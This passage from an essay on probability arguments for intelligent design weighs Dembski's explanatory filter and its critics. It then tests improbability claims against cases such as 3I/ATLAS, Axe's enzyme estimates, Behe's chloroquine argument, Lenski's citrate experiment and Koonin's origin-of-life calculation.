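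The conditions for specification also have problems. You could satisfy the requirement to work out a pattern by writing down every possible sequence of 41 draws, one of which must match. Dembski later dealt with this by accepting only patterns with short descriptions. The condition about background knowledge can stop us from rejecting a bad hypothesis. Suppose somebody claims that Smith got lung cancer partly from reading the novelist Ayn Rand, and a study finds that smokers who read Rand get cancer no more often than other smokers. The study is evidence against the claim, but Smith's 30 years of smoking still affect the probability of his cancer, so the condition fails and the filter does not let us reject the claim.

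The one-half rule has odd results as well. Suppose Jones buys one of the 10,000 tickets in a lottery and wins. If this is the only lottery in history, and the other conditions hold, we have to conclude that it was unfair. If there have been more than about 7,000 such lotteries, we cannot conclude this, even if Jones's cousin ran the draw. Both mistakes come from ignoring how probable the win would be if somebody had cheated. It is also unclear whether to count only lotteries with 10,000 tickets, or only those won by someone called Jones.

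Fitelson and colleagues also object to the universal limit. People can describe at most 10¹⁵⁰ events, but it doesn't follow that each event they describe must have a probability above one in 10¹⁵⁰. Dembski's limit makes more sense if the patterns are fixed in advance. With at most N patterns, each with a probability below 1/(2N), there is less than an even chance that any of them will ever occur. But this calculation depends on accurate probabilities, which are hard to estimate in biology.

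Even successfully ruling out regularity and chance would not obviously show that somebody had designed the result. In the filter, "design" means whatever is neither regularity nor chance, and Dembski allowed in his 1998 book that this need not involve an intelligent agent. In *Detecting Design by Eliminating Chance*, Dembski (2012) admits that he had used the word both for this logical category and for the action of an intelligent agent. He connects the two by arguing that when an event fits an improbable, independent pattern, it is more plausible that an agent made it fit than that chance did. This argument relies on a comparison between design and chance that the filter was supposed to make unnecessary.

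### Do likelihoods depend on specification?

Dembski replies that people who compare likelihoods are already using specifications without admitting it. We observe one particular sequence of ballots, not "at least 40 Democrats". To calculate the probability of "at least 40 Democrats", he argues, his critics have to group 42 sequences together, and they cannot choose this group without first recognising a pattern.

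The comparison avoids this problem because the figure of 14 billion to 1 came from the exact sequence, not the group of 42 sequences. We can also use likelihoods to distinguish Caputo's record from an innocent one. On fair draws, a jumbled sequence of 21 Democrats and 20 Republicans is exactly as improbable as Caputo's. It would be far less probable than that if a cheat were favouring the Democrats 95% of the time, so it favours fair draws by more than 100 trillion to 1.

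Dembski's point does apply to the choice of hypotheses. Somebody could look at the jumbled sequence and suggest that Caputo had intended exactly that result. Under this hypothesis the sequence has a probability of 1, which is 2.2 trillion times its probability under chance. But there are 2.2 trillion hypotheses of this kind, one for each sequence. If they are all equally plausible beforehand, each gets such a small share of the prior probability that the advantage disappears. The hypothesis that a Democrat would favour Democrats avoids this problem, because anybody could have thought of it before seeing the record.

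Patterns matter mainly because some of them are what we would expect an agent to produce. The philosopher Robin Collins, whom Dembski quotes, suggested defining specification in roughly this way. Timothy and Lydia McGrew, philosophers who defend some design arguments, have said that specification has no "epistemic relevance".

### What the second edition changed

The first edition of *The Design Inference* discussed the origin of life but did not apply the method to natural selection. Dembski did that in *No Free Lunch* (2002). In 2023 the Discovery Institute, the main organisation promoting intelligent design, published a second edition with Winston Ewert as co-author and a long chapter on evolutionary biology. The Panda's Thumb's *Dembski and Ewert dump functional information* (2024) describes the main change, a new measure called algorithmic specified complexity.

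This measure is the length of a sequence minus the length of a description of it. A thousand heads in a row takes 1,000 binary digits to write out but only a few words to describe, so it scores highly. A random sequence usually scores close to zero because it has no description much shorter than itself. High scores rarely occur by chance because there are far fewer short descriptions than long sequences, so only about one random sequence in 2ᵏ has a description k digits shorter than itself.

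The new measure makes the idea of an independent pattern more precise, but it does not rule out evolution as the source of such a pattern. *Dembski and Ewert wish upon a star* (The Panda's Thumb, 2024) objects that Dembski and Ewert never explain why natural selection could not build up a high score step by step. The book describes its biological examples with phrases such as "binds ATP" but does not calculate how long those descriptions are. A short description also has nothing to do with survival. *A philosopher reviews "The Design Inference", 2nd edition* (The Panda's Thumb, 2026) imagines a whale that grows up to look exactly like a sequoia tree and so has a very high score, but does not live long.

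Ewert had already accepted the main difficulty in 2014, when he wrote that it was "deeply fallacious" to use complex specified information, Dembski's earlier measure, to establish that evolution is improbable, because one has to show the improbability first. In his new introduction, quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *New Edition of Dembski's Design Inference* (2023), Dembski says that his approach in biology was to "piggyback" on the work of Douglas Axe and Michael Behe. His method therefore cannot show that a biological feature is improbable. At best, we can use it to decide what to conclude if biologists have already found that the feature is too improbable to have evolved.

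### What would a designer do?

To compare design with evolution by their likelihoods, we need to know how probable a biological feature would be if somebody had designed it. With Caputo, we can make a fair guess because we know what party officials want and what they can do. Sober's main objection to design arguments in biology is that we don't know the aims or abilities of a designer of living things. Eyes like ours would be probable if the designer wanted animals to have them and could make them, but not if the designer had other aims or less skill.

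Design advocates could assume that the designer wanted exactly the eyes we find, but then they would be inferring the designer's aims from the evidence those aims are meant to explain. Defenders of chance could likewise assume whatever accident they needed. Sober therefore asks for independent evidence of the designer's aims and abilities.

Sober's objection also counts against a popular argument for evolution. Stephen Jay Gould argued that no sensible designer would have given the panda its clumsy "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone that it uses to strip bamboo. Sober thinks we do not know what a designer of pandas would have wanted either.

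Dembski agrees that these probabilities are unavailable, but he thinks it is a mistake to ask for them. Nobody can say how probable it was that Shakespeare would write his sonnets, he argues, because designers invent things. He also points out that archaeologists can recognise a tool without knowing what it was for, as Sober admits in a footnote. They can, but they still know a great deal about people and how they work stone. Saying that a designer is unpredictable doesn't help design advocates either, because if a designer might equally well have made anything, no feature of living things is evidence for one.

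Dembski also imagines aliens who arrive with proof that they have been able to build organisms for hundreds of millions of years, and that they were on Earth at key moments in life's history. Design would then look like a better explanation of life, although the facts of biology had not changed. He asks why evolution should be vulnerable only once the aliens arrive. But learning that a possible cause was present normally makes it a more likely explanation of the same facts. If the police learn that a safe-breaker was staying next door to a burgled house, he is more likely to be the burglar, even though the facts of the burglary have not changed.

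In a more promising reply to Sober, Lydia McGrew argued in 2004 that we often do not need to know a designer's motives, because we can learn from known agents how often intelligent beings make things of a certain kind. If people often build machines whose parts depend on one another, and mindless processes hardly ever do, then such a machine is evidence for design. This argument works well if the designer resembles us, but Sober would say that we do not know whether a cell's designer would. It is also unclear which human products a cell should be grouped with.

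Maarten Boudry and Bert Leuridan reject intelligent design, but they also think Sober's limits on auxiliary assumptions, the background claims that connect a theory to observations, are too strict. In *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong*, they argue that these limits would rule out plainly valid everyday reasoning. A detective who finds an empty safe, for example, may infer from the same scene both that there was a thief and what the thief wanted. Boudry and Leuridan think design in biology is testable, and that it fails because it conflicts with the evidence and does not unify the facts well. They also defend arguments from imperfections, such as Gould's about the panda.

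Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics* (forthcoming in a book edited by Ruse and Dembski), largely agrees with Sober. For him, it is enough that a theory makes some observation more or less probable, given well-supported auxiliary assumptions; it need not be falsifiable. He takes intelligent design to be the claim that an intelligent designer produced everything that has complex specified information. Because this claim places no limits on what the designer is like, we can match any designer who would probably have made a given feature with another who probably would not. Lutz concludes that the claim does not change the probability of any observation.

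If he is right, no observation can support the claim, because by Bayes's theorem an observation makes a theory more probable only if the theory makes the observation more probable. Design advocates cannot fix this by adding just any testable statement to their theory. Lutz gives the example of adding that cats have holes in their fur where their eyes are. The combined theory is testable, but only because of the part about cats. He thinks advocates would have to say something about the designer's intentions, which they might learn about by looking for messages on untouched stone or for answers to questions. Creationists do say more by identifying the designer as the God of the Bible, but Lutz thinks the evidence then counts against them unless they revise other parts of science to protect their view.

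One could dispute Lutz's conclusion by averaging over possible designers and giving more weight to those who resemble agents we know. That would produce a probability, but people who chose different weights would get different answers. An appeal to an unknown natural mechanism has the same weakness. The difficulty would remain if scientists allowed supernatural causes, so it does not come from methodological naturalism.

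### Stone tools and arson

Scientists infer design when they know something about who the designer might be and how they might have worked. Archaeologists identify stone tools by how the flakes came off, signs of wear and where the stones were found. These inferences can go wrong. In 2016 Tomos Proffitt and colleagues reported that wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil smash stones together and produce sharp flakes that look very like early human tools, though nobody has seen the monkeys use them. Archaeologists now have to consider whether some simple flakes were made by accident.

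Many fire investigators made a more serious mistake for decades by taking finely cracked window glass as a sign that an arsonist had used petrol or something similar to make a fire burn fast and hot. Experiments in the early 1990s showed that spraying water on hot glass produces the same cracks. The investigators had ruled out only the accidental causes they knew about, which did not include water.

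Methodological naturalism does not exclude design as such, because toolmakers and arsonists are part of nature. It would not exclude an alien engineer either, a possibility astronomers recently had to consider.

### The interstellar object 3I/ATLAS

On 1 July 2025 an ATLAS survey telescope in Chile found an object moving too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold it. It was the third object astronomers had seen arrive from outside the solar system, and they named it 3I/ATLAS. Later that month Adam Hibberd, Adam Crowl and the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb wrote a paper on whether it might be alien technology. They described the paper as largely a teaching exercise and thought the object was by far most likely natural. But Loeb later published a growing list of the object's oddities.

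Some of these came with probabilities. The object's path lay within five degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit but ran opposite to the planets, which would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. Hibberd and colleagues calculated that an object arriving at a random time would pass so close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter no more than 0.005% of the time. Loeb also noted that the object had come from within nine degrees of the source of the "Wow!" signal, a strong radio burst from 1977, which had a probability of about 0.6%. Multiplying the three figures gives about one in 1.7 billion.

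But nobody had picked out these features before 3I/ATLAS arrived. Its path would have been just as close to the plane if it had travelled in the same direction as the planets, and counting that possibility doubles the 0.2%. The choice of planets was also flexible, since there are 56 ways to choose three out of eight. 3I/ATLAS came no closer to Venus than about 97 million km, more than twice the distance at which Venus passes the Earth.

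In Dembski's terms, the calculation left out the specificational resources. If people could have remarked on 200 features of each of the three interstellar objects, and each feature had a probability of 0.2%, the chance of at least one coincidence would be 1 − 0.998⁶⁰⁰, or about 70%. The 200 is a guess, and nobody knows the right number, so it is very hard to say how surprising a coincidence is when people notice it only afterwards.

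It is also hard to say how probable this path would have been if aliens had sent the object. Hibberd and colleagues suggested that a path near the plane of the planets' orbits would give a craft easy access to the planets, and that passing behind the Sun, as seen from the Earth, would let it manoeuvre in secret. They worked out these aims after seeing the path. If the object had come in over the Sun's poles, someone could easily have thought of a different aim.

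3I/ATLAS gave off gas and dust as the Sun warmed it, as a comet should. The James Webb Space Telescope found that the gas was rich in carbon dioxide, and other telescopes detected signs of water. Loeb compared the object's nickel vapour, which seemed to have no iron with it, to industrial alloys. But astronomers had already found nickel vapour in ordinary comets and in the previous interstellar object, 2I/Borisov.

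At a news conference on 19 November 2025, NASA officials said that all the evidence indicated 3I/ATLAS was a comet, and astronomers classify it as one. In December, Breakthrough Listen, which searches for signals from other civilisations, still checked it for artificial signals with the Green Bank radio telescope in West Virginia. The search found none, though the telescope could have detected a transmitter of about a tenth of a watt.

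## How improbable are the steps that evolution needs?

Dembski's method for inferring design works only if someone has already shown that a feature of living things is too improbable to have evolved. Critics of evolution have offered several estimates of how improbable such features are, and biologists have tested some of the claims behind those estimates. The estimates concern evolution after life began, not the formation of the first replicator.

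### One random draw or many selected steps

Cells build proteins by linking 20 kinds of amino acids into chains. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. If only one of them is a useful protein, a single random draw has one chance in 10¹³⁰ of finding it.

Now suppose we start with a chain in which all 100 units are wrong. We change one randomly chosen unit at a time, and keep the change only if it corrects that unit. When k units are still wrong, the chance that the next change corrects one of them is k/100 × 1/19, so the expected wait is 1,900/k attempts. Adding up the waits from k = 100 down to k = 1 gives about 9,900 attempts, which is fewer than the number of new mutations a flask of bacteria produces overnight.

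In *Intelligent Design and the Nature of Science*, Brigandt points out that mutations occur in thousands of organisms at once and that selection retains the best variants, so evolution does not start from scratch in every generation. The biologist Richard Dawkins called this process cumulative selection. Critics who compare evolution to a tornado assembling a Boeing 747 in a junkyard leave it out.

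But we got the figure of 9,900 by making generous assumptions. We assumed that every correct unit, including the first, improves the chain, and that an organism with any of the intermediate chains can live and breed. We also assumed that good changes never disappear by chance, and we chose the target in advance, which evolution does not do.

The assumption about intermediate chains matters most. If correct units help only in fixed pairs, and an organism with half a pair dies, then both units must change together. With two random changes per attempt, this would take about 8 million attempts. If the units help only in groups of four, it would take about 2 trillion. For any real feature, we therefore need to know how many changes must occur together before selection can favour them.

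### How rare are working proteins?

The most quoted figure for proteins comes from Douglas Axe, a molecular biologist who later worked at the Biologic Institute, a laboratory associated with intelligent design. In 2004 he estimated that perhaps only one in 10⁷⁷ amino-acid sequences of a certain length would perform a given enzyme's job. If evolution had to draw sequences at random, it would be extremely unlikely to find one that worked.

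*Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (The Panda's Thumb, 2007) describes how Axe studied a section, 153 amino acids long, of an enzyme that bacteria use to break down penicillin. He began with a weakened version that differed from the natural enzyme at 22% of its positions and worked at 25 °C but not at 37 °C. He then picked four groups of ten positions and randomly swapped in other amino acids, keeping the general pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling ones. To see which variants still worked, he exposed bacteria carrying them to a low dose of a penicillin-like antibiotic and checked whether they grew.

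In two of the groups, about three variants in 10,000 worked. In another, one in 100,000 did, and Axe found none in the last. From these results he calculated that about 38% of the substitutions at a typical position would leave the enzyme working. For all 153 positions, that gives 0.38¹⁵³, or about one in 10⁶⁴. He reached one in 10⁷⁷ by also estimating how many sequences have a suitable pattern and how many other protein shapes might do the same job.

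Small errors in the 38% change the answer greatly. If the true figure were 50%, the result would be one in 10⁴⁶ instead of one in 10⁶⁴. Axe had a sensible reason for using a weakened enzyme, since the natural one is so stable that it can absorb a lot of damage, which would have hidden the effect of each change. But The Panda's Thumb objects that he deliberately chose a version that was unusually easy to break, so his results may not apply to enzymes in general. At least one other family of enzymes, with a quite different structure, also breaks down penicillin-like drugs, and nobody knows how many more structures could do so.

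Other researchers have started with random sequences and looked for any that do something useful. Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak did this in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001). They made about 6 × 10¹² random proteins, each 80 units long and attached to the RNA molecule that encoded it. They then looked for proteins that stuck to ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. They copied the RNA of those proteins, used it to make more, and repeated the process. They found four kinds of ATP-binding protein, unrelated to one another or to any known natural protein.

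Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one random sequence in 10¹¹ could bind ATP. *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001) cautions that some of the early proteins seemed to use their attached RNA to bind ATP, so proteins that could bind it without RNA might be rarer. But this is far from enough to explain the gap between one in 10¹¹ and one in 10⁷⁷.

Most of the gap arises because the two experiments measured different things. Keefe and Szostak accepted any protein that bound to ATP. Axe estimated how many sequences could fold into a stable shape and speed up a particular chemical reaction, which is much harder for a protein to do. He also started near one known enzyme and extrapolated to sequences he had not tested, whereas Keefe and Szostak sampled random sequences directly. Each estimate could be roughly right for what it measured, but neither gives the probability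 that evolution would produce some kind of useful protein.

More recent searches have found some useful functions to be far more common than one in 10¹¹. Frumkin, Vassallo and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of antiphage functions from random sequence libraries*, put about 100 million random genes into *E. coli* and exposed the bacteria to a virus that kills them. They found 358 genes that protected their hosts, or about one in 280,000. In another set, built to favour water-repelling amino acids, they found 4,516, or about one in 22,000. The same random-gene method had earlier yielded about 2,000 sequences that block a bacterial toxin.

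The protective genes worked in simple ways. Some set off a stress response that made the bacteria coat themselves in slime, and others reduced the number of surface proteins the virus attaches to. A few seemed to work as RNA, without making a protein. Frumkin and colleagues note that their libraries do not reproduce the conditions in which new genes arise in nature, and that they have not tested for side effects outside the laboratory. But the bacteria benefited, and selection can act on that benefit however crude its cause. These experiments refute the claim that useful sequences are always too rare to find at random.

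The claim may still be true of complicated enzymes. In *A methodology for calculating the rarity of diverse proteins* (2025), Brian Miller, who is also at the Biologic Institute, gives even more extreme figures than Axe's. He used experiments that measured how often proteins still worked as changes accumulated. For the penicillin-breaking enzyme, the proportion that worked fell faster with each added change. Miller calculated that at most one sequence in 10¹¹⁹ would work, even on his more cautious assumptions.

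The measurements Miller used for this enzyme covered variants with up to 14 changes, while the calculation covers variants with 100 or more. He acknowledges that how the decline continues beyond the tested range "has never been determined for any protein". He is right, though, that random libraries have yielded mostly simple functions such as binding. In 2007 Burckhard Seelig and Szostak obtained new enzymes that join pieces of RNA, but they started from a natural protein with a stable shape and randomised only two of its loops.

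However, biologists usually think that complicated enzymes evolved from earlier proteins rather than from random sequences. A cell can accidentally copy a gene, and then one copy can change while the other keeps doing the original job. Penicillin-breaking enzymes are structurally related to the enzymes that bacteria use to build their cell walls, so the ancestors of the penicillin-breaking enzymes probably already had most of the right structure. Miller himself writes that complicated proteins need a continuous path of working sequences, along which natural selection would have to search only a minute fraction of the possibilities, but he doubts that such paths are common. Biologists have reconstructed parts of some paths but not the complete history of most enzymes. Working sequences could be very rare and still form a continuous path, so their rarity alone can't settle whether one exists.

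### Behe and chloroquine resistance

Michael Behe based his argument on malaria parasites, not on a calculation about random sequences. Doctors treated malaria with the drug chloroquine for decades before resistant parasites became widespread. The malaria specialist Nicholas White estimated that resistance arises about once in 10²⁰ parasites. A malaria patient carries about a trillion (10¹²) parasites, so resistance would arise in about one of every 100 million patients.

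*Flunking the Behe challenge!* (Moran, 2014) quotes a passage in which Behe compares resistance to two malaria drugs, chloroquine and atovaquone. About one parasite in a trillion is spontaneously resistant to atovaquone. Chloroquine resistance is much rarer, and Behe argued in *The Edge of Evolution* (2007) that this is because it requires two mutations, neither of which helps by itself.

White's figure is based on resistant strains that spread far enough for doctors to notice. To spread, a newly resistant parasite has to survive in its patient and get into a mosquito, so the necessary mutations may be considerably more common than one in 10²⁰. Resistance also involves other genes. According to *Chloroquine resistance evolution in Plasmodium falciparum*, a mutation in another of the parasite's transport proteins spread from 0% to 97% of parasites in the Gambia between 1984 and 2014.

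Summers, Dave and colleagues (2014), in *Diverse mutational pathways converge on saturable chloroquine transport*, tested how many mutations the main resistance protein needs to transport chloroquine. The drug builds up in the compartment where the parasite digests blood, and resistant versions of the protein carry it out. The researchers put more than 100 versions into frog eggs and measured how much chloroquine each one moved.

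Every known resistant strain has a change at position 76 of the protein, but this change had no significant effect by itself. When it was combined with a change at position 75 or position 326, the protein moved 19% and 45%, respectively, as much chloroquine as the versions from the corresponding resistant strains. As few as four changes gave full activity.

Behe said that this study "confirms a key inference" of his book (reported in The Panda's Thumb, *Best ID Takedown of 2014*, 2014). The biochemist Laurence Moran said that the study "refutes and discredits" Behe's scenario, because the resistant strains have at least four mutations and some of these are nearly neutral (quoted in *Does Summers et al Validate Behe?*). Moran accepts the figure of one in 10²⁰ but attributes it to a need for four mutations (quoted in *Winston Ewert develops his dependency graph model further*).

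Behe was right that the protein normally needs at least two mutations before it moves a useful amount of chloroquine. Moran agreed that resistance takes several mutations, and wrote on his blog Sandwalk (2014) that biologists had long known this. But two may not be enough to protect a parasite. When Summers and colleagues put two versions of the protein, each with three mutations, into living parasites, the parasites accumulated less chloroquine, but the drug still inhibited them at about the same dose.

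The experiments also support cumulative selection. One resistant strain has eight mutations in this protein. If each had a chance of one in a billion, the chance of getting all eight at once would be one in 10⁷², and no such parasite would ever have existed. Behe agrees that resistant parasites evolved, so this strain must have accumulated its mutations in stages. Summers and colleagues found a possible order for the mutations in which, after the first two, each one either increased the amount of chloroquine the protein moved or left it about the same.

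In his larger claim about evolution in general, Behe argued that a feature requiring two such pairs of mutations would have a chance of one in 10²⁰ × 10²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰. About 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived, according to an estimate that Frumkin and colleagues cite, so he concluded that such features lie near or beyond the limit of what evolution can do. Sandwalk's *CCC's and the edge of evolution* (2014) calls the book "very interesting and provocative" and says its main argument is harder to dismiss than many of Moran's colleagues think.

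Multiplying the two chances is correct only if neither pair helps without the other. If one pair is useful by itself, selection can spread it through the population, and the other pair can then arise in any of its descendants. Behe also applied his limit to the many places in every cell where proteins attach to one another. Nobody has shown that a typical attachment is as hard to evolve as chloroquine resistance, and binding is the kind of function found most readily in random libraries. Myers (2014), in *Quote mined by Casey Luskin*, accepts that the odds are "very long" for one specific pair of changes in one protein, but denies that this shows how hard evolution is in general. The experiments have confirmed Behe's premise about malaria, but nobody has established his general limit.

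### How long would two mutations take?

Mathematicians can estimate how long a population has to wait for two particular mutations. In 2008 Rick Durrett and Deena Schmidt modelled a change in how an animal controls one of its genes. One mutation disables a short stretch of DNA that a control protein binds to, and a second creates a new binding site nearby.

If both mutations had to happen in the same birth, their chance would be the product of two very small probabilities. But if the initial mutation is harmless, its carriers can have descendants, and by luck they occasionally have a great many. Any of these descendants can acquire the other mutation. Durrett and Schmidt used this formula for the chance of success in each generation:

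2N × u₁ × √u₂

Here N is the effective population size, and u₁ and u₂ are the rates of the first and second mutations. The calculation for humans uses an N of 10,000, a u₁ of one in 10 million and a u₂ of one in 300 million. The chance is about one in 8.7 million per generation. At 25 years per generation, the wait is about 216 million years. If both mutations had to happen in the same birth, the wait would be about 17,000 times longer.

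Behe had estimated in his book that humans would have to wait 10¹⁵ years for a double mutation like the one behind chloroquine resistance, about 5 million times longer than Durrett and Schmidt's 216 million years. He replied in 2009 that their model made the first mutation too easy, because any of 30 changes would disable the old stretch of DNA, while chloroquine resistance requires particular changes. He also stressed that his own figure came from real parasites, not a model.

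Behe's point about the 30 changes is correct, and allowing for it raises the wait to about 6.5 billion years. That is longer than the Earth has existed, but less than 1/100,000 of his estimate. Even 216 million years is far too long for human evolution, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees less than 10 million years ago. A small population that breeds slowly is unlikely to get a particular pair of mutations, chosen in advance, if neither is useful without the other.

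The wait is shorter in larger populations. For fruit flies, Durrett and Schmidt calculated a wait of about 9 million years for the pair of mutations, or 400,000 years if the completed pair is mildly beneficial. *Evolution of Complexity. Molecular Aspects of Preassembly* cites these results as evidence that evolution in tiny steps is "horrendously slow". These waits are long by human standards, but fruit flies of this genus have existed for tens of millions of years.

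*The waiting time problem in a model hominin population* reports a 2015 computer simulation of a population of about 10,000 human ancestors. In the simulation, a specific pair of DNA letters took 84 million years on average to appear and become established, and a specific string of five letters took 2 billion years. According to the paper, Durrett and Schmidt got shorter times by choosing favourable cases, such as those in which an incomplete string is already useful, and even they calculated a wait of 650 million years for a perfect match to a string of eight letters.

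But the simulated population also had to find one string that the programmers had chosen beforehand. Suppose that 1,000 different pairs of mutations would each have been about as useful. The expected wait for any one of them would then be a thousandth as long, or 6.5 million years instead of 6.5 billion. The 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the right number. These models therefore confirm that a particular pair is improbable in a small population, but they do not show that human evolution ever needed any particular pair.

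### Citrate and Lenski's bacteria

Biologists can sometimes watch a rare step happen and then test why it was rare. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same strain, and he and his colleagues have kept them growing ever since. The bacteria live on a small daily supply of glucose. The liquid they grow in also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present, so any mutant that could use it would have a large food source to itself.

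For more than 30,000 generations, none of the 12 populations of bacteria could eat citrate, although each had produced billions of mutations. By generation 31,500, one population contained bacteria that could. The other 11 still could not after 60,000 generations.

In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported a test of two explanations. The bacteria might have needed a single, extraordinarily rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or an ordinary mutation that worked only in bacteria that already had certain earlier mutations. Lenski's team had frozen samples of each population every 500 generations, so the researchers could revive bacteria from different dates and let them evolve again.

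Bacteria from later samples evolved the ability to eat citrate significantly more often than bacteria from earlier ones. None of 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain gained the ability, nor did any of 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. If a single rare mutation were the explanation, old and recent bacteria should have been equally likely to gain it, so the researchers concluded that a preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000.

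The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but they switched it on only when there was no oxygen. Genetic analysis later showed that at the crucial step, an accidental duplication put a copy of this gene next to a DNA switch that is on when oxygen is present. At first the bacteria could eat only a little citrate, but further mutations made them much better at it.

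In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich argued that the long wait resulted from how Lenski ran his experiment. Minnich, an advocate of intelligent design, had testified for the school board at Dover. His team gave *E. coli* plenty of time with citrate and little else to eat, and obtained 46 separate citrate-eating mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. The mutants had the same kinds of mutation as Lenski's bacteria. The team concluded that the step was not a unique event and that it had produced no new genetic information.

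Blount and Lenski replied that they had never called the step impossible under other conditions. In their own experiment, the late bacteria had done better than the early ones under the same conditions, and Minnich's results did not change that. They also considered the ability to eat citrate when oxygen is present a real novelty, even though it came from rearranging existing genes.

Both teams' measurements can be right. The chance of the step was below about one in three trillion per cell for the original strain in the 2008 tests, and much higher when citrate was almost the only food. Anyone who quotes a probability for an evolutionary step should therefore say which organisms and conditions it applies to. A design advocate showed that this step was much easier than it had looked, which is awkward for critics of evolution.

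### Counting the outcomes that would have worked

Most of these arguments use the probability of the outcome that actually happened, which is usually the wrong one. Brigandt points out that the series of mutations leading from a remote ancestor to a living species will always be extremely improbable. To judge whether evolution was likely to solve a problem, we need the combined probability of all the solutions that would have worked.

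In 2017 Tyler Starr, Lora Picton and Joseph Thornton counted such solutions for an ancient protein, an ancestor of the receptors that respond to steroid hormones such as oestrogen and cortisol. It controlled genes by attaching to a particular DNA sequence, but more than 400 million years ago one of its descendants began to attach to a different one. Thornton's group had earlier worked out the ancestral protein's probable structure by comparing its living descendants, and had then made the protein in the laboratory.

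The part of the protein that recognises DNA had changed at three positions. Starr and colleagues made versions with all 160,000 possible combinations of amino acids at those three positions and one other, and tested them in yeast. More than 800 of them, or about one in 200, attached to the new DNA sequence at least as well as the version that had evolved, and some did so by different chemical means.

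The experiment also showed how much depends on luck. Starr and colleagues obtained these results in a protein that already had 11 other changes from its history. Some such changes had to come first for the new function to be possible, but they did not improve it themselves, so selection for that function could not have favoured them. Other preparatory changes could have made some of the alternatives possible, and evolution from a slightly different protein would probably have reached a different result.

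The researchers examined only four positions in one protein and did not look for solutions elsewhere in the protein or in other genes. The true number of alternatives must be larger, but nobody knows by how much. Critics therefore cannot treat the chance of the historical outcome as the chance that evolution would find some solution. Defenders of evolution cannot give a general figure either, because nobody has counted the alternatives for most complex features.

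## What if the origin of life was a fluke?

Most replies to the large improbabilities quoted against evolution depend on natural selection, which had nothing to work on until the first replicator formed. Calculating the odds of an enzyme or an eye as if it arose in a single random draw is a mistake, but that method might be roughly right for the first replicator. Scientists have no established theory of how life began, yet nearly all assume the cause was natural. If methodological naturalism protects any belief from improbable evidence, it should protect the belief that life began naturally.

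### Koonin's estimate

In *The cosmological model of eternal inflation*, the evolutionary biologist Eugene Koonin (2007) proposed that life began with a certain kind of replicator, even though he calculated that it had less than one chance in 10¹⁰¹⁸ of forming anywhere in the observable universe.

Modern cells need proteins to copy their genes and genes to make proteins. They make proteins by translation, in which a large molecular machine joins amino acids in the order that an RNA molecule specifies. Many researchers think that RNA came first, because some RNA molecules, called ribozymes, speed up chemical reactions, and one of them might have copied others. Koonin saw two difficulties. The ribozymes known in 2007 could add only about ten units to an existing strand, slowly and with too many errors (chemists have since made much better ones). Translation also seemed useless until it produced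 working proteins, so it was hard to see how selection could have favoured its early parts.

He therefore suggested that a simple system for copying and translation had formed by chance. He thought it would need at least 1,800 nucleotides, the units of RNA: about 1,000 for the translating machine, 300 for ten small molecules that carry amino acids to it, and 500 to encode a protein that copies RNA. There are four kinds of nucleotide, so a chain of 1,800 has more than 10¹⁰⁸⁰ possible sequences.

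Koonin then estimated how many RNA sequences could have formed. He assumed 10²¹ habitable planets, each the size of the Earth, with RNA forming in 1% of a layer ten kilometres thick. If one molecule formed in every cubic centimetre every second for ten billion years, the total would be about 1.5 × 10⁶¹. That is enough to expect one particular sequence of about 102 nucleotides to form once, but far from enough for a particular sequence of 1,800.

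He called this a toy calculation and deliberately assumed far too much RNA. But he also assumed that only one sequence would work, which lowers the estimated odds. If 102 of the 1,800 positions needed a particular nucleotide and the rest could hold any, we would expect about one such system in the observable universe. Nobody knows how many positions matter. The amount of RNA affects the answer much less, since ten thousand times as much would raise the 102 by only about seven.

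To make such an improbable event believable, Koonin used eternal inflation, a cosmological theory in which space keeps expanding and endlessly forms new universes. If space is infinite, and any finite region can have only a finite number of histories, then every history that physics allows happens infinitely many times. Life would be extraordinarily rare but certain to arise somewhere, and we could find ourselves only in a place where it had arisen.

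The journal printed its reviewers' comments with the paper. Itai Yanai praised the proposal as bold and elegant, though "science-fiction-like". Sergei Maslov warned that places able to make RNA in quantity might be so rare that their rarity would matter more than the improbability Koonin had calculated. Eric Bapteste asked why copying and translation had to arise together, since selection might have built translation gradually if copying came first. He also wondered what would stop biologists from appealing to the multiverse for other hard problems.

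David Krakauer raised the most serious objection. He wrote that Koonin's hypothesis could still be true even if somebody discovered a good mechanism for the origin of copying and translation, and that "nothing can render it false."

Koonin replied that his specific hypothesis could be refuted by showing how evolution could start from something simpler, such as RNA that copies RNA, and go on to produce translation. Evidence that life had begun independently on several planets in the observable universe would also refute it. In a draft of the paper, Koonin wrote that two separate origins within the Solar System would be enough. But he conceded that such discoveries would not refute his broader idea, because chance would still have to produce whatever simpler thing evolution started from. Krakauer was therefore largely right, but only about the broader idea.

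### Counting bits

In *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, Robert Endres (2025) estimated that a first cell would need about a billion bits of information. He based this mainly on the size of a computer simulation of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a very simple bacterium, which takes up about 140 megabytes. To reach a billion bits in 500 million years, the chemistry had to accumulate only two bits a year. Endres estimated that the chemicals in a small droplet on the early Earth could supply about 100 bits a second, so nearly all of that information could be lost and the total still reached in time.

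This assumes that the chemistry never loses information it has gained. Endres also considered a random walk, in which the chemistry sometimes gains information and sometimes loses it. If the direction changed about once a year, a cell would take some 10¹⁷ years to form, or about ten million times the age of the universe. For a cell to form in 500 million years, the process would have to keep the same direction for about 250 million years at a time.

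These waits are so long because Endres had the random walk move at two bits a year, the slowest speed that would succeed if it never reversed direction. At 100 bits a second, his formula gives a wait of only about 1.6 million years, even if the direction changes every second. The true speed depends on how much useful material early chemistry retained, which nobody has measured.

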